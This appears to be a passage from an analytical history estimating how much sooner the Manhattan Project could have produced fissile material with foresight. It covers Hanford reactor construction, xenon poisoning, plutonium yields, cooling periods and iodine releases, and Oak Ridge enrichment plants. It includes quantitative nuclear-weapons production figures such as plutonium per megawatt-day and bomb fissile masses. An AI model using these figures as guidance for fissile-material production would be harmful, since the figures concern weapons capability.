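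DuPont seems to have used most of that opportunity. In an account the Nuclear Museum published, a construction worker remembered three shifts, with electricians, pipefitters and millwrights all working around the reactor at once. Extra workers could have helped fill those shifts when a trade was short, but DuPont could not have added a fourth shift. The average tradesman at Hanford was not skilled enough to work on the reactor, and everyone who did needed a security clearance.

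Crews also got around the lack of space by doing some of the work elsewhere. The front and rear walls of the shield arrived as finished blocks of about ten tons each. For the separation plants, crews assembled equipment and pipes in a shop, loaded them onto flat railway cars and lowered them into place by crane. Complete drawings would have allowed more of this, because a shop can't build a part in advance if its dimensions may still change.

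Nichols's memorandum also shows that each further reduction in the time between completing Hanford's three reactors would require a larger increase in workers. It estimates that completing the second and third reactors over the eight months after the first would take 38,000 workers, while doing so over six months would take 42,000 and over four months 48,000. Saving the first two months would therefore take 4,000 extra workers, and saving the next two would take another 6,000 (own calculation). The third reactor actually started about five months after the first, for which the same figures imply a workforce of about 45,000 (own calculation). That is almost exactly the peak Hanford reached, so the estimates look reliable. But the extra workers would have brought forward only the second and third reactors, and the memorandum includes no option for completing the first one sooner.

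### Taking workers from Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge was the obvious place to find more workers, because a planner who wanted only plutonium bombs could have cancelled its electromagnetic and gaseous diffusion plants, or never started them. Popp and colleagues put the peak construction force at 20,000 on the electromagnetic plant and just over 19,600 on the gaseous diffusion plant, which together come close to Hanford's peak.

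The trades needed at Oak Ridge and Hanford probably overlapped a good deal. A plant that pumps gas through thousands of connected tanks needs pipefitters and welders, and one that runs on huge electromagnets needs electricians. There doesn't seem to be a published breakdown of Oak Ridge's workforce by trade. But Hanford was desperate for only a small number of workers. The 198 soldiers equaled 1% of the peak workforce on the gaseous diffusion plant (own calculation).

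In the autumn of 1943, however, moving workers from the electromagnetic plant to Hanford would have done little good. The plant already had 10,000 construction workers that September, but Hanford had nowhere to house them, except perhaps carpenters who brought their own huts. By the summer of 1944 the camp could hold about 39,000 people in barracks and huts, besides those in trailers, and the shortage of workers in certain trades had become a more pressing problem than housing. Pipefitters from Tennessee could then have helped with the second reactor and the separation plants, and might have brought the separation plants forward by a few weeks, perhaps a month or two (own estimate).

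Some workers would have refused to go. The Tennessee plants were on the other side of the country, and Hanford had trouble keeping the people it hired. The loan scheme for electricians, which protected their seniority and paid their fares both ways, suggests a workable method, but it brought in hundreds of people rather than thousands.

### How long construction would have taken

Hanford's two other wartime reactors are the best check on how much time finished drawings could save. D and F Reactors were near copies of B Reactor, with the techniques already worked out, yet they went up no faster. Crews staked out D Reactor on 6 December 1943 and F Reactor on 18 February 1944, and operators began loading each almost exactly a year later. B Reactor took 11 months from staking out to first slug. The comparison is not entirely fair, because DuPont staggered the three on purpose and in October 1944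 moved workers from D and F to the western separation site. D Reactor was also due for completion in mid-October, so its construction may have taken only about ten months. Still, if missing technical knowledge had been the main thing slowing B Reactor, the copies should have been clearly quicker.

The much smaller pilot reactor at Oak Ridge gives a rough lower bound on construction time. According to Gosling, DuPont broke ground there in February 1943 and started up the reactor nine months later, even though its designers were still at work during construction.

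The estimates below assume that complete drawings existed when the site opened in mid-March 1943. All figures are this report's own calculations or estimates, in months, rounded to the nearest half.

| Stage | Actual | Likely | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site opens to staking out the reactor | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Foundation, to the start of assembly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Shield walls, base and graphite | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
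| Finishing work and tests, to the first slug | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 14 | 10 |

In the likely case, operators load the first slug in mid-May 1944, four months early. Most of the gain comes before work on the reactor starts. The estimate allows four months for housing and recruitment before that work, because Hanford had only limited housing by late May 1943 and its national recruiting system was not working until July. Drawings issued by mid-July would do just as well as drawings on day one, and the answers-only rules already allow for that. Once reactor work starts, the estimated saving is only a month, mainly from avoiding the late equipment and some of the trial and error in assembly.

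In the shortest case, the first slug goes in around mid-January 1944, eight months early. This requires a good camp within two months, full crews of skilled workers on every shift and no late deliveries. The radiation shield must also start arriving after four or five months instead of the actual ten, which a planner could arrange by ordering the steel before the site opened. But ten months in total is probably too optimistic, because nobody built a Hanford reactor in close to the eight months this schedule allows after staking out.

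An earlier reactor would also need an earlier separation plant. T plant began processing slugs about three and a half months after B Reactor received its first slug. To keep the same interval in the likely case, T plant would have to be ready by the end of August 1944. A single plant took nine or ten months after large crews arrived, and the two western plants took twelve, so large crews would have to start between late August and late November 1943 (own calculation). The carpenters were building barracks during almost exactly that period.

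Cancelling the second western plant, which never processed any slugs, would have freed some workers, and using huts would have freed more. Without such changes, the separation plant would have become the bottleneck, and part of the four months saved on the reactor would have been lost waiting for it.

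## From reactor start-up to enough plutonium for a bomb

B Reactor began producing plutonium late on 26 September 1944. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (Wellerstein, 2025) estimates that Los Alamos had received about 6.4 kg of plutonium from Hanford by 30 May 1945, eight months later. The first plutonium bombs each contained about 6.2 kg, so Los Alamos could not have made one much before then. The first separation plant was working by the end of December, so construction explains little of the wait. Most of the time was spent raising the reactors to full power, irradiating the uranium slugs and letting them cool.

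### How fast a reactor makes plutonium

A reactor's output depends on how much heat it produces. One megawatt-day is the heat from running at one megawatt for a day, and Popp and colleagues give a simple rule for reactors that burn natural uranium:

plutonium made per day = about 0.75 g × power in megawatts.

A Hanford reactor at its planned 250 megawatts therefore made about 188 g of plutonium a day, or 6.2 kg in 33 days. Three reactors together made about 560 g a day, or 6.2 kg in 11 days (own calculations).

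The rule gives the rate at which plutonium forms inside the slugs, which is very different from the rate at which it becomes available for use. *Iodine-131 Releases from the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (Heeb 1993) reproduces the reactors' daily output. B Reactor and its twin, D Reactor, had together made 6.2 kg of plutonium by 3 January 1945 (own calculation from the daily figures). Los Alamos did not receive that amount until almost five months later.

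In January the plutonium was spread through about 500 tons of uranium, with roughly 12 g in each ton (own calculation). To collect all of it, operators would have had to empty both reactors and dissolve all the uranium. Hanford's two separation plants together dissolved only about 240 tons by the end of August 1945. It made more sense to leave the slugs in the reactors until each ton held more plutonium. Heeb gives the operators' target as about 200 megawatt-days per ton, which by the output rule means about 150 g of plutonium per ton. At that level, about 41 tons of uranium would yield enough plutonium for a bomb (own calculations).

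### The xenon shutdown

The first reactor shut down within a day of starting. Operators raised B Reactor to 9 megawatts in the early hours of 27 September, and after about an hour they noticed the power falling. They could not stop the fall, and by half past six that evening the reactor had shut down completely. It started again the next morning, but its power fell again when they raised it.

The staff first suspected a water leak or something in the water that absorbed neutrons, but found no evidence of either. The reactor's recovery suggested that it was making a substance that absorbed neutrons and decayed within hours. The chain reaction would stop as the substance built up and restart once enough of it had decayed. Enrico Fermi and DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt separately identified the substance as xenon-135, a gas that forms as the products of fission decay. Walter Zinn, a physicist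 at the research reactors near Chicago, then ran one of them at full power for twelve hours and saw the same pattern. Xenon-135 absorbed neutrons about 70 times as strongly as any substance then known.

The pilot reactor at Oak Ridge had been running for almost eleven months by then without revealing the problem. A colleague of Zinn's looked for the effect there and found nothing. So DuPont had not learned from the pilot what it most needed to know about reactor physics, and running the pilot for longer before building Hanford might not have helped.

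The remedy was to load more uranium, so that enough neutrons were left over after the xenon had taken its share. The physicists calculated how much power the reactor could sustain:

| Tubes loaded | Sustainable power (megawatts) | Days to make 6.2 kg at that power (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 590 |
| 1,600 | 94 | 88 |
| 2,004 | 216 | 38 |

George Graves of DuPont had added the extra tubes by filling in the corners around the Metallurgical Laboratory's circle of about 1,500. Linear interpolation between the first two rows suggests that a reactor with only 1,500 tubes could have sustained about 80 megawatts and would have taken over three months to make enough plutonium for a bomb (own calculation). The 2,004-tube reactor later ran steadily at 250 megawatts, so the physicists' figures were somewhat pessimistic.

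DuPont's extra tubes therefore provided much of the benefit that foresight would have. They avoided a rebuild that might have taken many months, but there was still a delay because operators had not yet loaded them.

### From first operation to full power

Each reactor reached full power much faster than the one before.

| Reactor | Slugs loaded | First operation | Full power | Days from first operation to full power (own calculation) |
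|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 13 September to 28 December 1944 | 26 September 1944 | 4 February 1945 | 131 |
| D | 5 to 10 December 1944 | 17 December 1944 | 11 February 1945 | 56 |
| F | 15 to 19 February 1945 | 25 February 1945 | 8 March 1945 | 11 |

B Reactor started slowly, producing 15% of its full output in October, 23% in November, 34% in December and 75% in January. Over those four months it lost the equivalent of 78 days at full power, or about 14.5 kg of plutonium by the output rule, enough for two bombs (own calculations from the daily figures in Heeb). Some of the loss came from running at low power and some from not running at all. Between 6 October and the end of the year, the reactor produced almost nothing on 24 of the 87 days.

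The supply of slugs may explain part of this. The workshops had only just learned to seal slugs reliably, and B Reactor had 834 of its 2,004 tubes loaded when it first ran with cooling water on 18 September. Operators then loaded more tubes in stages, and power rose from about 30 megawatts in early October to 90 by the end of the month.

But a shortage of slugs can't explain why B Reactor was still only partly loaded in December. Operators filled D Reactor in five days at the start of that month, and they could have put those slugs into B Reactor's empty tubes instead. If B Reactor had about 1,500 tubes loaded by then, and the workshops had made slugs at a steady rate since September, there would have been enough to fill B Reactor by late October. If most of the output came later, as it probably did, the date would be nearer mid-November (own estimates). It is not clear why the operators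 waited until 28 December. They may have wanted to see how the reactor behaved at each stage, or other equipment may not have been ready.

After that date, both reactors had all the fuel they could hold, but neither reached 250 megawatts until February. Their power rose almost together, from about 180 megawatts at the start of January to 230 to 240 at the end, and they reached full power a week apart. It seems more likely that the managers were deciding how hard to push this kind of reactor, and raised the limit for both, than that each crew was learning to run its own. If the crews had been learning separately, B Reactor's three-month lead should have put it well ahead. By the time F Reactor started, the managers already knew that 250 megawatts was safe.

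On the estimates above, slug supply could account for at most four to seven weeks of the 120-day fall from 131 days to 11, or roughly a quarter to two-fifths. The rest came from learning, first about xenon and then about running at high power. The slug shortage also came largely from missing knowledge, so foresight could have removed most of the 120 days.

It might not have removed them all. F Reactor's operators had colleagues nearby with months of practice, while the first crew at Hanford would have had only instructions. But D Reactor started up when the site had less than three months' experience, and it still reached 180 megawatts in 11 days. Two to four weeks to full power seems a reasonable allowance for a first reactor with a full load of good slugs (own estimate).

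### How long the slugs stayed in the reactor

Published figures for the irradiation time differ. Hayes gives about six weeks for B Reactor, while other accounts give about 100 days, or 90 to 120 days. Histories of Hanford describe operators discharging a quarter of the tubes every four to six weeks. At that rate, a slug would stay in the reactor for four rounds, or 16 to 24 weeks (own calculation).

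Part of the disagreement arises because more neutrons pass through the centre of the reactor than the edges, so slugs at the centre are ready sooner. Heeb calculates that in a reactor running steadily at 250 megawatts with 250 tons of uranium and the usual target of 200 megawatt-days per ton, the central slugs would be ready after 130 days and the outermost after 383.

The early discharges took place before the target was reached. The slug counts and energy figures used for this table come from Heeb. The last three columns are this report's calculations, based on the output rule and the usual weight of a slug.

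| Date | Reactor | Energy released in the discharged slugs (megawatt-days) | Megawatt-days per ton | Plutonium (kg) | Running total (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 to 29 November 1944 | B | 215 | 27 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 26 to 28 December | B | 268 | 44 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 18 January 1945 | B | 432 | 65 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 22 to 23 February | B | 969 | 99 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 8 to 9 March | B | 1,201 | 119 | 0.90 | 2.31 |
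| 15 March | D | 1,058 | 105 | 0.79 | 3.11 |
| 22 March | B | 1,919 | 145 | 1.44 | 4.55 |
| 29 March | D | 1,273 | 127 | 0.95 | 5.50 |
| 12 April | B | 2,362 | 179 | 1.77 | 7.27 |

The table leaves out two tiny discharges and F Reactor, which had started too recently to contribute much. B Reactor's discharges first reached the target of 200 megawatt-days per ton on 20 May.

These records largely reconcile the published times. D Reactor's first three large discharges came 88, 102 and 123 days after it started, which fits both "about 100 days" and "90 to 120 days". Six weeks at full power would give central slugs about 65 megawatt-days per ton, the same as B Reactor's discharge of 18 January (own calculation). Six weeks may therefore be about right for the earliest batches, if counted as time at full power, but it is far too short for the slugs that supplied most of the first bomb's plutonium.

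Discharging a quarter of the tubes every four to six weeks seems to have been a later practice. From April to July 1945, B Reactor's operators discharged only 3% to 5% of the slugs at a time, usually about two weeks apart. Then, in the four weeks from 29 August, they made four large discharges that together removed about a quarter of the load (own calculations).

Operators could therefore partly choose the irradiation time. They could take slugs out early and process more uranium for each gram of plutonium, or wait and process less. They could not wait indefinitely, because longer irradiation also builds up plutonium-240. In November they discharged the first slugs while these still contained very little plutonium, presumably to give Los Alamos some plutonium to study and the separation plant some slugs to practise on.

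### The cooling period

Iodine-131, one of the radioactive products that decayed during the cooling period, mattered especially for people living nearby. When crews dissolved the slugs, it escaped up the chimney, settled on the land and entered the food supply. The body concentrates iodine in the thyroid gland.

Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8 days, so half of it is gone after 8 days and three-quarters after 16:

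fraction left = 0.5 raised to the power (days ÷ 8).

After 37 days about 4% is left, and after 60 days about 0.5% (own calculations).

Heeb matched reactor discharges to the batches that each separation plant dissolved, which gives the actual cooling times:

| Month | Uranium dissolved (tons) | Average cooling period (days) |
|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | 4 | 33 |
| January 1945 | 4 | 38 |
| February | 7 | 53 |
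| March | 7 | 50 |
| April | 35 | 43 |
| May | 50 | 37 |
| June | 34 | 37 |
| July | 40 | 37 |
| August | 61 | 37 |

The average rose to about 60 days in 1946 and nearly 100 by the end of 1947, so Hanford did rush its slugs through in 1945 compared with later years.

Some accounts describe a much larger cut in cooling time. Histories of Hanford report that operators, under pressure in July and August 1945, reduced it to less than 30 days, and possibly to 15. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have stated that in the first few years Hanford processed fuel "after only a few days of cooling". Heeb's monthly averages do not fit either claim well. They show no dip that summer, though a few hurried batches might not show up in an average. The National Academies also judged the operating records behind Heeb's work comprehensive and complete, so those records seem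 more reliable than the other accounts.

Operators could physically have processed slugs sooner. The campaign group WISE International reports that Oak Ridge dissolved some fuel after five days, and that Hanford dissolved fuel after 16 days for the Green Run, a deliberate release of radioactive material in 1949. Cutting the wait from 37 days to 16 would have saved three weeks on the first bomb, but each ton of slugs would have released about six times as much iodine (own calculation). The actual releases were already large. Heeb estimates them at 685,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) from 1944 to 1947, with 81% of that escaping in 1945 (own calculation).

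Foresight could not have changed the half-life of radioactive iodine, and it might have lengthened the cooling period, because a planner who knew how iodine reached people through food would have had a stronger reason to wait. The planner could also have installed the filters and scrubbers that Hanford later added to its chimneys, and then processed the slugs sooner for the same release. But building that equipment would have required more labor when the site was already short of pipefitters.

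### Separation and shipment

Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium 38 days after T plant dissolved its first slugs. The crews were running an untried plant by remote control, so a slow first run is not surprising.

Processing soon became faster. Heeb finds that an average of 3.4 days passed between dissolving a batch and starting to extract its plutonium. By the end of April the two plants had dissolved slugs containing about 3.7 kg, and Los Alamos had received that much by about 19 May. This suggests that plutonium took about 19 days to get from dissolving to delivery, about half as long as the first batch took (own calculations).

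Wellerstein finds a gap of about 10 days between plutonium leaving the process at Hanford and appearing in the Los Alamos accounts. The plutonium probably spent much of that time waiting for a truck. According to Wellerstein, Hanford normally shipped whatever was ready once a week by road, and the journey took 36 hours. Hanford began sending plutonium by air in late July. It could have done so from the start, which might have saved most of a week without any new knowledge.

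T plant does not seem to have held up the reactors. By the end of March it had dissolved about 21 tons of slugs, almost exactly what the reactors had discharged by 20 January (own calculation). The next large discharge did not come until 22 February, and those slugs still had to cool. Crews had dissolved the first slugs after 33 days, but they waited about 50 days before dissolving the batches they handled in February and March. Those batches held only about half a kilogram of plutonium, so the extra two or three weeks can't have mattered much.

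In the summer of 1945, operators in the separation plants tried larger batches to speed up production. They didn't know how much plutonium solution they could collect in one place without starting a chain reaction. Knowing the correct limits would have let them use the largest safe batch from the first day, but this would have saved little time on the first bomb because the plants were usually waiting for slugs.

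### Comparing the model with the deliveries

All this can be checked against Wellerstein's monthly figures. The Hanford columns come from a graph in the Army's secret history, and the Los Alamos column from a separate graph of plutonium received.

| Month | Separated at Hanford during the month (kg) | Hanford total at month's end (kg) | Los Alamos total, nearest date (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1945 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
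| February | 0.2 | 0.5 | |
| March | 0.3 | 0.9 | |
| April | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 (2 May) |
| May | 6.9 | 8.5 | 6.4 (30 May) |
| June | 5.2 | 13.7 | 12.5 (27 June) |
| July | 6.6 | 20.2 | 18.7 (1 August) |
| August | 12.6 | 32.8 | 27.6 (29 August) |
| September | 11.7 | 44.5 | |
| October | 20.1 | 64.6 | |
| November | 21.5 | 86.1 | |
| December | 15.9 | 102.0 | |

The Hanford figures are rough because Wellerstein worked from a poor microfilm copy of a graph with no legible scale and inferred the units from similar graphs in the same file. One pixel represents about 1.2 kg, and the totals for January to April are all within about one pixel of each other, so they are of little use for judging any single month. The graph's values were within about 10% of Hanford's shipping records for three of the first four months of 1947 and nearly 30% too low for the fourth (own calculation). The Los Alamos figures,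 which Wellerstein also read off a graph, look more dependable because the last one, 27.6 kg, is almost the same as the 27.5 kg in an inventory from that date.

The output rule agrees well with the Los Alamos figures. The rule gives 0.69 kg of plutonium in the slugs discharged by 20 January. T plant finished dissolving those slugs in March, and Los Alamos had received about 0.7 kg by 18 April. The running total of discharges passed 6.2 kg on 12 April, and Los Alamos had that much 48 days later. A cooling period of about 37 days leaves 11 days for everything else, which is too few if separation and shipment took 19. However, the 12 April discharge brought the total to 7.3 kg, so the crews could deliver the 6.4 kg that Los Alamos had by 30 May without processing all of that discharge.

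Another curve on the Hanford graph may also support the rule, if it shows the energy released in discharged slugs. At the end of March it reads about 7,300 megawatt-days, and the discharges from B and D Reactors add up to about 7,340 (own calculation). Wellerstein guesses that the curve shows tons of uranium processed, but that fits much less well, because it would put the total at about 70 tons by August 1945, while Heeb's records give about 240. The energy reading is only a guess too, since it matches poorly for January and February. If it is right, Hanford had separated about 0.8 g of plutonium per megawatt-day by April 1947, close to the 0.75 g in the rule.

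At full power, three reactors should make about 17 kg of plutonium a month. All three were at full power by the end of March 1945, but Hanford did not separate that much in a month until October. From April to July the reactors should have made nearly 70 kg, while the separation plants recovered about 19 kg (own calculations). Most of the difference was still in the reactors or in slugs that were cooling. A new plutonium works has to build up this stock before its deliveries can match its production, so the rate of one bomb every 11 days is almost no help in estimating when the first one will be ready.

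### How much sooner the first 6.2 kg could have arrived

The actual delay from B Reactor's first operation to a bomb's worth of plutonium at Los Alamos was 246 days. It took 198 days to discharge enough slugs, and another 48 to cool them, extract the plutonium and deliver it.

Under answers only, most of the saving would have come from the start-up period. B Reactor alone had discharged more than 6.2 kg by 26 April, after producing as much energy as it would in 125 days at full power. If it had reached full power within two to four weeks and stopped for a few days in total to change slugs, it could have produced that much energy in about 140 days. Adding the same 48 days gives about 190 days, or just over six months, which would have saved about eight weeks (own estimates). D Reactor would have contributed little by then if it had still started in December.

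Under answers and early commitment, the planner could have shortened the delay further by discharging slugs somewhat earlier and making more use of T plant, which dissolved only 21 tons in its first three months but 54 tons in October 1945 alone. These changes might have saved another month, and sending the plutonium by air might have saved a few more days. The shortest plausible delay is about five months (own estimate). This assumes that the separation plant was ready when the slugs were, which would have been harder to arrange if the reactor had also started early.

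Foresight could therefore have cut two to three months from this eight-month stage. Most of the remaining time would have gone to irradiation and cooling. More reactors would have shortened the irradiation, because each could have produced part of the first 6.2 kg of plutonium, but only if crews had finished them at about the same time as the first reactor.

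## The enriched-uranium route with hindsight

Oak Ridge finished shipping the uranium for its first bomb in mid-July 1945, about seven weeks after Los Alamos had enough plutonium for one (own calculation). Uranium could have been the faster route if foresight had saved much more time at Oak Ridge than at Hanford. That looks possible at first, because so much went wrong at Oak Ridge. One plant broke down repeatedly, another stood without its most important part, and the Army didn't begin the third until mid-1944. The project also abandoned the centrifuge, which is now the cheapest way to enrich uranium.

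### The four methods and what delayed them

Electromagnetic separation sends electrically charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field. The lighter atoms follow a tighter curve, so a collector can catch them separately. The Y-12 plant did this in two steps, using large groups of machines called Alpha racetracks and then Beta racetracks. Crews broke ground in February 1943. Managers postponed the first racetrack's start once, to 1 November, and then missed that date. For weeks, hardly any machine held a steady beam, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Construction of Building 9201-1 (Alpha 1)*. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil were short-circuiting the magnets, and Groves shut the racetrack down on 15 December. The second racetrack started in mid-January 1944 but, according to Gosling, ran only intermittently because repair crews could not keep up with electrical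 failures and defective parts.

Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas against a barrier full of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, so a plant has to repeat the step in thousands of stages. The K-25 plant had 2,892 of them. Its planners expected it to supply most of the project's uranium-235, but by late summer 1943 they still had no barrier that worked. They cut the plant back to making partly enriched feed for Y-12, and Gosling links this to the decision to double Y-12's capacity. Groves chose between two rival barriers in January 1944. In April the first section of the building was ready for test runs, but fewer than half of the barriers from the pilot plants were usable. The operators did not let in uranium gas until January 1945, according to Popp and colleagues.

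In thermal diffusion, a uranium compound sits in a tall column between a hot surface and a cold one, and the molecules containing the lighter isotope, uranium-235, gather near the hot surface. The method needs no moving parts. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had developed it by 1942, but the Army did not break ground on its own plant, S-50, until July 1944. All the sections were in place by January 1945, and the plant reached full operation in March. S-50 could raise the share of uranium-235 only from 0.71% to about 0.86%.

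A centrifuge spins the gas in a cylinder, which drives the heavier molecules towards the wall. At first, many American scientists thought this was the most promising method. In 1941 it received nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to Wellerstein's *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). But the machines shook violently at certain speeds, and their seals, motors and bearings kept failing. The project's leaders left the centrifuge out of their plans for full-scale plants in November 1942 and ended work on it in January 1944. The pilot plant was meant to have 24 machines but only ever ran two. These details come from the Department of Energy's *Centrifuges*.

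### How much uranium Oak Ridge shipped

Wellerstein reconstructed the shipments from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos from a graph in the Army's secret history. Each rate is the average since the previous date, and the last column is this report's calculation.

| Date | Enriched uranium shipped so far (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | Rate (g a day) | Days to make 64 kg at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 1944 | 2.6 | 67.5% | | |
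| 21 October | 3.3 | 68.9% | 53 | 1,212 |
| 28 October | 3.7 | 69.3% | 58 | 1,100 |
| 19 November | 5.4 | 70.6% | 77 | 833 |
| 4 March 1945 | 26.4 | 77.2% | 200 | 320 |
| 25 March | 31.9 | 78.1% | 262 | 245 |
| 22 April | 38.7 | 79.0% | 241 | 265 |
| 20 May | 44.6 | 79.9% | 212 | 301 |
| 17 July | 64.3 | 81.6% | 340 | 188 |
| 12 August | 80.8 | 82.6% | 633 | 101 |
| 9 September | 104.4 | 84.5% | 842 | 76 |
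| 2 December | 204.9 | 88.9% | 1,197 | 53 |
| 30 December | 256.8 | 90.1% | 1,853 | 35 |

The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of uranium, about 80% of it uranium-235. Popp and colleagues put enriched-uranium production at about 70 kg by mid-August and another 165 kg by the end of the year. They are probably counting only the uranium-235, since Wellerstein's figures for uranium-235 alone are 67 kg on 12 August and 231 kg on 30 December.

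Output rose about 35-fold between October 1944 and December 1945. To find how long one bomb's worth takes at the later rate, divide the amount by the daily output:

64,000 g ÷ 1,850 g a day = about 35 days.

At the October 1944 rate, the same amount would have taken more than three years. Y-12 reached 1,850 g a day only with help from K-25, which by September 1945 was supplying it with uranium already enriched to about 23%. Construction crews handed over the last part of K-25 only that month. Knowing how to run the plants could have shortened the time it took to reach the later rate, but it would not have been enough to produce a bomb within five weeks of starting Y-12, because K-25 still had to be built.

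The electromagnetic plant contributed much more to the first bomb than K-25 and S-50 did. The Department of Energy's *The Uranium Path to the Bomb* states that it took all three plants to make enough uranium, which is true of the July date. In April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* reported that Oak Ridge had so far used only the electromagnetic method to reach the required purity and was just beginning to combine all three. By 22 April, Oak Ridge had shipped 60% of the 64 kg that the first bomb needed. If output had stayed at that month's rate of 241 g a day, it would have shipped the rest by about 6 August. Even if better feed from the other two plants caused all of the later rise in output, it brought the uranium forward by only about three weeks (own calculations).

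### Building the thermal plant a year earlier

S-50 is the clearest case at Oak Ridge of a plant built late because nobody had seen what it was good for. The Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* describes several missed chances. Bush and his deputy James Conant read reports on Abelson's work in the summer of 1942 and concluded that the method would take too long. Reviewers in early 1943 recommended more research but did not think thermal diffusion could replace gaseous diffusion. Roosevelt had also told the Army to keep the Navy out of the bomb project, so Groves knew little about Abelson's work.

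The reviewers had assessed a plant that would enrich natural uranium all the way to 90% uranium-235, and their assessment was right. Such a plant would have taken about 18 months to build and another 600 days to reach equilibrium, so it could not have delivered anything before 1946. In April 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using the method only for the first small step of enrichment and letting Y-12 do the rest, and Groves accepted within weeks.

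Once he had approved the plant, it went up quickly. Crews broke ground on 9 July and had the first section running by mid-September. (The Department of Energy dates the contractor's ninety-day deadline from 27 September, which looks like a slip for June.)

A slightly richer feed helps because an electromagnetic machine handles about the same amount of uranium whatever its composition. If the feed contains more uranium-235, the machine collects more in proportion:

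0.86 ÷ 0.71 = 1.21.

If the thermal plant had started a year sooner and Y-12 had therefore shipped 21% more from the beginning, total shipments would have passed 64 kg on about 14 June 1945 instead of 17 July, a gain of 33 days. But some of the actual shipments already benefited from enriched feed. If only the uranium shipped up to 22 April is increased by 21%, the date becomes about 23 June and the gain falls to 24 days (own calculations).

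The gain is therefore about three to five weeks. Historians estimate that the plant as built saved about a week, so the extra year would have been worth having. But Y-12 shipped only 2.6 kg in the nine months after its second racetrack started, so raising its output by a fifth with better feed would have added only about half a kilogram (own calculation).

S-50 took its steam from K-25's power station, where the first boiler started only in April 1944. A thermal plant finished before then would have stood idle unless it had its own boilers, but the loss would have been small because Y-12 was producing almost nothing that spring.

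A larger plant would have saved more time. Oppenheimer hoped to raise Y-12's output by 30% to 40%, and a 35% increase from the beginning would have produced 64 kg by the end of May, about seven weeks early (own calculation). Groves later wrote that he would have started much sooner and built a bigger plant if he had understood the possibilities. Either version requires knowing the answers and committing early, because the Army would have had to approve in 1943 a plant that it approved in June 1944.

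### Solving the barrier and the magnets in advance

Foresight about the barrier would have saved far more time than foresight about the thermal plant. If Kellex, the company that designed K-25, had known the right barrier from the start, it could have ordered a barrier factory soon after receiving its contract in December 1942. British experts who reviewed the actual plans a year later thought it would be nearly miraculous to build such a factory in four months and make all the barriers in another four. Even if both steps had taken twice as long, the barriers would have been finished in April 1944, when the first section of the building was ready for them (own calculation).

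The plant would still have needed testing for leaks, because the uranium gas is very corrosive and reacts with moist air. At K-25, this took several hundred people eight months. They could have tested the early sections while crews built the later ones, as they did in practice. With the right barrier, July 1944 seems a fair guess for letting in the first uranium gas, six months earlier than it happened (own estimate).

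Construction might have taken up some of those six months. At the end of 1944 crews had completed only 60 stages of K-25, about 2% of the total. It is hard to tell how many of the rest were waiting for barriers and how many for pipefitters and welders. Y-12 was also short of skilled labour, and Popp and colleagues report that its builder interviewed some 400,000 people. The plant also had to borrow silver from the Treasury for its magnets because the war effort needed the copper. The Department of Energy's *Y-12 Beta-3 Racetracks* puts the loan at almost 15,000 tons.

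Foresight would have helped Y-12 most by preventing breakdowns. Its operators would have known how to keep the oil clean, which parts would fail and how to run the machines. The improvements that Gosling credits for the progress of winter 1944–45 were mostly of this kind: better maintenance, better chemistry and a better schedule for moving material between plants. Foresight would also have prevented the repeated design changes during construction.

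One way to estimate the combined effect is to move the rise in output that began in late May 1945 to an earlier date. The table uses actual shipments up to the new starting date, then applies the rates from late May onward in their original order. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Rise in output moved forward by | Total reaches 64 kg | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months (actual) | 17 July 1945 | |
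| 3 months | about 20 May 1945 | 2 months |
| 6 months | about 11 March 1945 | 4 months |
| 9 months | mid-December 1944 | 7 months |

Starting the rise in production earlier would have saved less time than the length of the shift, because Oak Ridge shipped more than two-thirds of the first bomb's uranium before the rise began. An earlier rise would have replaced some of those slow months, so the faster production would also have had to supply the uranium they contributed.

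The most plausible shift under answers only is six months, which gives enough uranium in March 1945. The nine-month shift would require K-25 to be feeding Y-12 well by August 1944, less than a year after crews began building K-25. In the six-month case, an earlier thermal plant might save another week or two, but not the full three to five weeks, because K-25 would soon have supplied much better feed.

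Plutonium would probably still have been ready before enriched uranium. By the Hanford estimates, foresight would likely have saved four months on construction and about eight weeks on start-up and irradiation. Together, these savings would have moved the date for a bomb's worth of plutonium from the end of May 1945 to about the beginning of December 1944, provided the separation plant was ready in time (own calculation). With the plants the Army actually built, foresight would have widened plutonium's lead from seven weeks to about three months.

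The amount of uranium needed is the weakest assumption in this comparison. The 64 kg is the amount the gun-type bomb used, and implosion needs much less fissile material. By August 1945 Los Alamos was already considering implosion bombs that combined uranium with plutonium. If a better design had needed half as much uranium (an illustrative figure), the six-month case would have produced enough by the end of January 1945 (own calculation). That is still later than the plutonium, and the design would have given up the gun's simplicity, the uranium bomb's main advantage.

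### The case for centrifuges

If the planner had the answers and a free choice of plant, they could drop all three Oak Ridge plants and build centrifuges. The physicist Gregory Benford imagined this in his novel *The Berlin Project* (2017), in which the United States has an atomic bomb by 6 June 1944, though only one, according to Uchronia's page on the novel. Its main character is Karl Cohen, who worked on centrifuges during the war and later became Benford's father-in-law.

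Benford also argues outside fiction, in Boing Boing's *Making a Better World War II* (2017), that Groves's choice of gaseous diffusion over the centrifuge delayed the end of the war by about a year. He thinks another six months of work would have solved the centrifuge's problems "without question". Online forum posters have repeated the claim, and one adds that the project lacked a clever innovation, not an advanced material.

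In the novel, Cohen's group has a working centrifuge by mid-1941, and the project speeds up shortly after the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, according to a review by Fourmilab (2017). The bomb is ready 30 months later. At the same pace, a project that began with a working centrifuge on 13 August 1942 would finish in mid-February 1945 (own calculation). Counted from that date, Benford's schedule saves five months, so much of the year saved in the novel comes from starting sooner.

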